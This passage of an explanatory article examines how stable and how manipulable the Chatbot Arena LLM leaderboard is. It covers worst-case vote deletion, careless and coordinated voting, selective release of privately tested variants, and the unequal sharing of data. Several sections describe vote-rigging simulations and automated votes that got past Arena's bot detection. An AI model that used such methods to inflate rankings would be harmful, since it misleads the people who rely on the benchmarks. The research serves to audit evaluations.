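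In May 2026, *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) replicated the deletion test and also tried reversing votes and adding new ones. On the same Arena data, five deletions, three reversals or nine additions changed first place. On MT-bench, it again took 92 deletions, or 46 reversals. Reversing a vote has twice the effect of deleting it because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other.

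The two studies agree less on WebDev Arena, where models build web pages. Huang and colleagues needed 18 deletions, while Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179. Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest possible number, so the difference may come from the searches or from how each team handled ties.

### Why the worst case is not an error rate

The top model usually stayed first when votes were deleted at random, so the two votes don't show that Arena's ranking had a high chance of being wrong. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, about 575, in each of 100 trials, and the same model stayed first in 77 of them. When they deleted 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials. In the other eight datasets, including the basketball and tennis results, deleting 1% at random never changed the leader.

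The worst-case search is also one-sided, because it removes only votes that hurt the runner-up. GPT-4-0125-preview probably had some surprising losses too, and deleting a couple of those might have restored its lead. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review the two influential votes, it judged both untypical of what users would prefer. That is a reason to read those conversations, but not to delete the votes while keeping similar ones that favoured the other model.

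Allowing for uncertainty makes the ranking sturdier, but less than one might hope. Under Arena's older system of shared ranks, deleting 29 votes, or 0.05% of the total, was enough to change which models were first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a harder test, in which the lower model had to finish so far ahead that the two models' uncertainty intervals no longer overlapped. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as just reversing their order.

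The worst case becomes more relevant if somebody is choosing votes on purpose. Most bad votes are probably just careless.

### Careless votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, used an Arena release of about 55,000 votes to study users who click without caring which answer is better. They replaced some of the votes with random ones and followed three models:

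| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

Two of the three models moved five places when a tenth of the votes were random. They moved in opposite directions, which suggests chance among models with close scores more than a systematic effect. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles, so their scores were based on relatively few votes.

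Random votes mainly pull scores together. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of their battles. If a tenth of voters choose at random, it will win only 62.6%, and its measured lead will shrink to about 90 points. The order stays the same on average, but models with similar scores become harder to tell apart.

Zhao and colleagues found no study from which they could estimate the share of careless votes on Arena, so their figure of 10% is an assumption. Careless votes are also hard to identify by their disagreement with other votes, because conscientious people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement on qualities such as reasoning and writing style still ranged from only −0.12 to 0.27, where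 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter that removed every unusual vote would therefore remove many honest opinions. Comparing users' overall rankings of models might work better, since people who disagree about one answer often agree more about which models are good.

### Coordinated votes and Arena's defences

Votes intended to promote one model distort the ranking more than random votes do, because they all favor the same model. In a second simulation, Zhao and colleagues assumed that someone had deliberately cast a tenth of the votes for a chosen model. Each of the three models tested rose by at least four places.

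Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger simulation in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. They treated 90% of these as the existing record and the rest as votes that ordinary users cast during the campaign. They concluded that hundreds of coordinated votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. Earlier work had estimated that moving a model up one place would take more than 10,000 interactions with the site.

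In the main example, Microsoft's Phi-3-small-8k-Instruct rose 15 places with coordinated voting, compared with only one place after about 27,000 ordinary votes. The number of votes needed to gain a place depends on how closely the scores are packed, and a model near the top may face wider gaps, so a few hundred votes might not raise another model by 15 places.

Both studies ran simulations on old votes, so their results assume that the platform would have counted the new ones. Zhao and colleagues tested part of this assumption in October 2024 by submitting 100 automated votes to the live site, all of them ties to avoid favouring a model. The votes got past the bot detection. Min and colleagues had warned Arena about coordinated voting the month before.

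Arena already had defences in 2024, including limits on the number of votes from one internet address. It has since added or tightened the filters described earlier, for repeated prompts, questions about a model's identity and anomalous voters. The filter for repeated prompts covered the most frequent 0.1% when Zhao and colleagues described it, and now covers the most frequent 0.5%. In October 2025, according to its changelog, Arena also began removing the rare battles in which a model was paired with itself.

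These changes should make careless and coordinated voting less effective, but the changelog gives no detection rates, so we can't use the simulations to estimate how many votes a campaign would need today. The filters also can't remove the underlying weakness, which *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds in any leaderboard that relies on the Bradley–Terry model, even one run fairly and in good faith.

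### The best of several noisy scores

A developer can also gain places without any dishonest votes. Suppose it privately tests ten equally good variants of a model and releases the one with the highest score. The variants' scores differ only by luck, so the highest will usually overstate the model's true strength, on average by about 1.5 standard errors.

The next table converts this into points. It assumes that opponents' strengths are known and that 24% of battles end in ties, as in the November 2026 data.

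| Equal variants tested | Average excess in standard errors | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each | Excess after 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 8 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 19 points | 11 points | 6 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 12 points | 7 points |

The first few extra variants add the most to the excess, and going from 27 to 50 variants adds very little. Collecting more votes on each variant steadily reduces the excess.

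*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same effect of luck at the top of any sorted list. Private testing makes this worse because readers can't see how many attempts there were.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) gives readers a way to work out how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing. That number depends on how similar the variants' errors are. Related models that answer the same fixed set of questions tend to be lucky or unlucky together, so choosing the best of them raises the score less than choosing the best of as many independent ones. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants called for as much caution as 5 to 19 independent ones.

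This reduction is probably smaller on Arena, where two private variants usually receive different prompts from different voters. The random errors in their scores are therefore mostly independent, even if the models are nearly identical.

Yang and Chen also checked 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models by fixed tests. All but three were too small to be statistically convincing, even if developers had hidden no variants. One of the three, a claim to third place, would no longer be convincing if the developer had tried as few as three variants.

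### Private testing and the dispute over its effect

*The Leaderboard Illusion* provided evidence that developers were testing many variants on Arena. Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and traced unreleased models to their developers. They counted 27 from Meta, in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 from Meta were on the vision leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several models at once.

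Arena replied that every developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, including vision models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had done no private testing before launching variants for their own experiments that year.

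Arena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy could be misunderstood. It did so in its April 2026 policy. The dispute did not overturn the finding, although Singh and colleagues attribute the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta in the abstract they published with the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

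The two sides disagreed more sharply about how many points private testing is worth. Singh and colleagues first put the gain at about 100 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical note, Arena objected that their simulation had drawn scores at random from a bell curve instead of using the Bradley–Terry model, and that the width they chose for the curve had determined the result. Arena's own simulation started from real Arena data and submitted the same model many times. It produced the gain mentioned earlier, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives 12 for the same case, so Arena's figure is believable for equally good variants.

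Singh and colleagues amended their claim in the main text of their May 2025 version, which describes a simulation with battles and a Bradley–Terry fit and reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants. A summary box still gives the old figure of about 100 points for 10 variants.

Much of the remaining difference comes from whether the simulated variants differed in strength. Arena's were identical, so any gain was luck. Those in the amended simulation were not, so a developer could also gain by finding one that voters liked better. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck alone would give the best of 20 a gain of only about 10 points.

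Arena argues that finding the best variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark. This is a good argument about the score, because a variant that voters really prefer deserves a higher one, provided the developer releases that same variant. But a rival that submits only one model can't choose among variants, and the voters' favourite may not be the best model for other work. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick showed how far a developer could tailor a model to Arena's voters.

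### One model with two scores

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena objected that the original report had left out the confidence intervals, which overlapped. The amended version includes them, at roughly ±21 points for each copy. The margin of error on the gap between them is therefore about ±30 points, and the scores of two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, even when the scoring works correctly.

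The experiment still supports the argument about selection, because a developer that could publish either score would choose 1,069 and gain several places for the same model. With intervals this wide, choosing the better of two identical copies would raise the published score by about 6 points on average.

Singh and colleagues then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about ±34, so part of it probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked. Two versions are too few to show how much developers usually gain this way.

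### Fresh votes and the "preliminary" label

Arena's other main argument is that fresh votes remove the selection bias. Votes cast after the developer has chosen a model can't have influenced the choice, so they have no built-in tendency to favor that model.

Suppose a variant has 3,000 votes before release and a score that is 12 points too high. If those votes stay in the calculation and the mix of opponents doesn't change, another 3,000 new votes will cut the excess to about 6 points. After 27,000 new votes in total, it will be close to 1 point. The bias therefore fades, as Arena says, but it is largest at launch, when news reports are most likely to quote the score.

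Leaving out all votes from before the release would remove this bias immediately but widen the intervals. Arena has recalculated scores from recent votes at least once. On 12 July 2026, it restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards, not including text, to votes from 1 July onwards.

In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to mark models as "provisional" if their developers had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and to keep the mark until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. In the example above, about 7 of the 12 excess points would remain after those votes.

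The "preliminary" label that Arena actually introduced, on 18 September 2025, covers more models because it applies regardless of how many variants the developer tested. Arena doesn't say how many fresh votes a model needs to lose the label. Readers can tell from the label that the score may shift, but it doesn't correct the score or show how many variants the developer tried.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the results of all private tests and to limit each developer to a small number of variants at a time, such as three. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena still sends the results of private tests only to the developer, which can withdraw an unreleased model. The policy sets no fixed limit on variants beyond what the system can handle.

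### Who receives the votes and prompts

Testing on Arena also gives developers data. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it, so it collects more user prompts when it tests more variants or its models appear more often. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena objected to the 8.9% figure and said that open models had received 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Arena counted open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma as open. Adding the two groups in the amended paper gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Singh and colleagues kept the remaining share, 61.4% for proprietary models,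 in their conference slides.

The sampling rates were also uneven. A single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day in the data, while the highest rate for Reka, a smaller developer, was 3.3%. Arena did not dispute this. It pointed to its policy of showing the best models more often, regardless of developer, and said the largest developers often had several of the best.

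More data is useful only if past prompts help with future ones. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 short conversations that Cohere had received through Arena and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. They then gave three versions of a small Cohere model the same amount of training but different shares of Arena data. They tested each version against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with a language model as judge. For comparison, they also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

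| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena replied that this result isn't reliable evidence about its own leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation describes models in general, and it may not hold for a model that has trained on similar prompts and learned to write answers that the automatic judge scores highly.

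The experiment makes it likely that Arena data helps a model answer Arena-style prompts, but it can't show how many points the model would gain from human voters. It also doesn't show that OpenAI or Google used their data this way. According to The Decoder, Arena's team sees no harm in developers doing so, because it thinks a model that learns from the data will suit more people's preferences. Arena's current policy still allows it to share conversations with developers that test unreleased models, to help improve those models.
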